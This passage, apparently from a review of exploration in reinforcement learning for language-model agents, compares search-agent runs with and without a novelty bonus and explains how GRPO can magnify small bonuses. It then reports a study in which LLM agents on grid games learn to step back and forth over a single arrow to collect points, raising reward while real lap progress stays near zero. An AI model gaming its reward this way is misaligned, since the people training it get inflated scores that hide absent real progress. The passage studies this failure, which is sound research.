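| Exact-match reward | 850 | 78% |
| Exact-match reward | 1,000 | 81% |
| Exact-match reward and novelty bonus | 700 | 78% |

The run with the bonus ended at step 700 because of a memory conflict on a shared computer. Its result is lower than the final result of the run without the bonus, but equal to that run's result at step 850. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the bonus helped or did harm.

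Zhai and colleagues suggest that the bonus helped little because the agent already varied its searches. Before training, it produced about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at each question. Agents that start from scratch need exploration bonuses because they rarely reach anything useful, whereas this agent answered 36% of the hardest questions correctly on a single attempt.

GRPO may also give a small bonus too much influence. Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail, and one earns the 0.1 novelty bonus. The average reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so that attempt receives an advantage of about 2.6. A correct answer among seven failures would receive the same advantage. So when every answer is wrong, the agent learns to search differently, whether or not the new search is better.

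Competence can also stop an agent from exploring. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games, using rewards from a program. In one game, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns points for stepping onto arrows. The agents soon learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The larger models' reward rose to about 22, while a hidden measure of real progress ended near 0, out of a possible 50.

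These agents could read the grid well enough to find a source of points quickly, and training reinforced collecting those points before the agents had ever completed a lap. In another game, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed a similar shortcut but did not prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its words. A small bonus did not stop the agents from using these shortcuts, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. To complete a lap, an agent has to follow a different plan for many steps, and varying its words does little to help it find such a plan.
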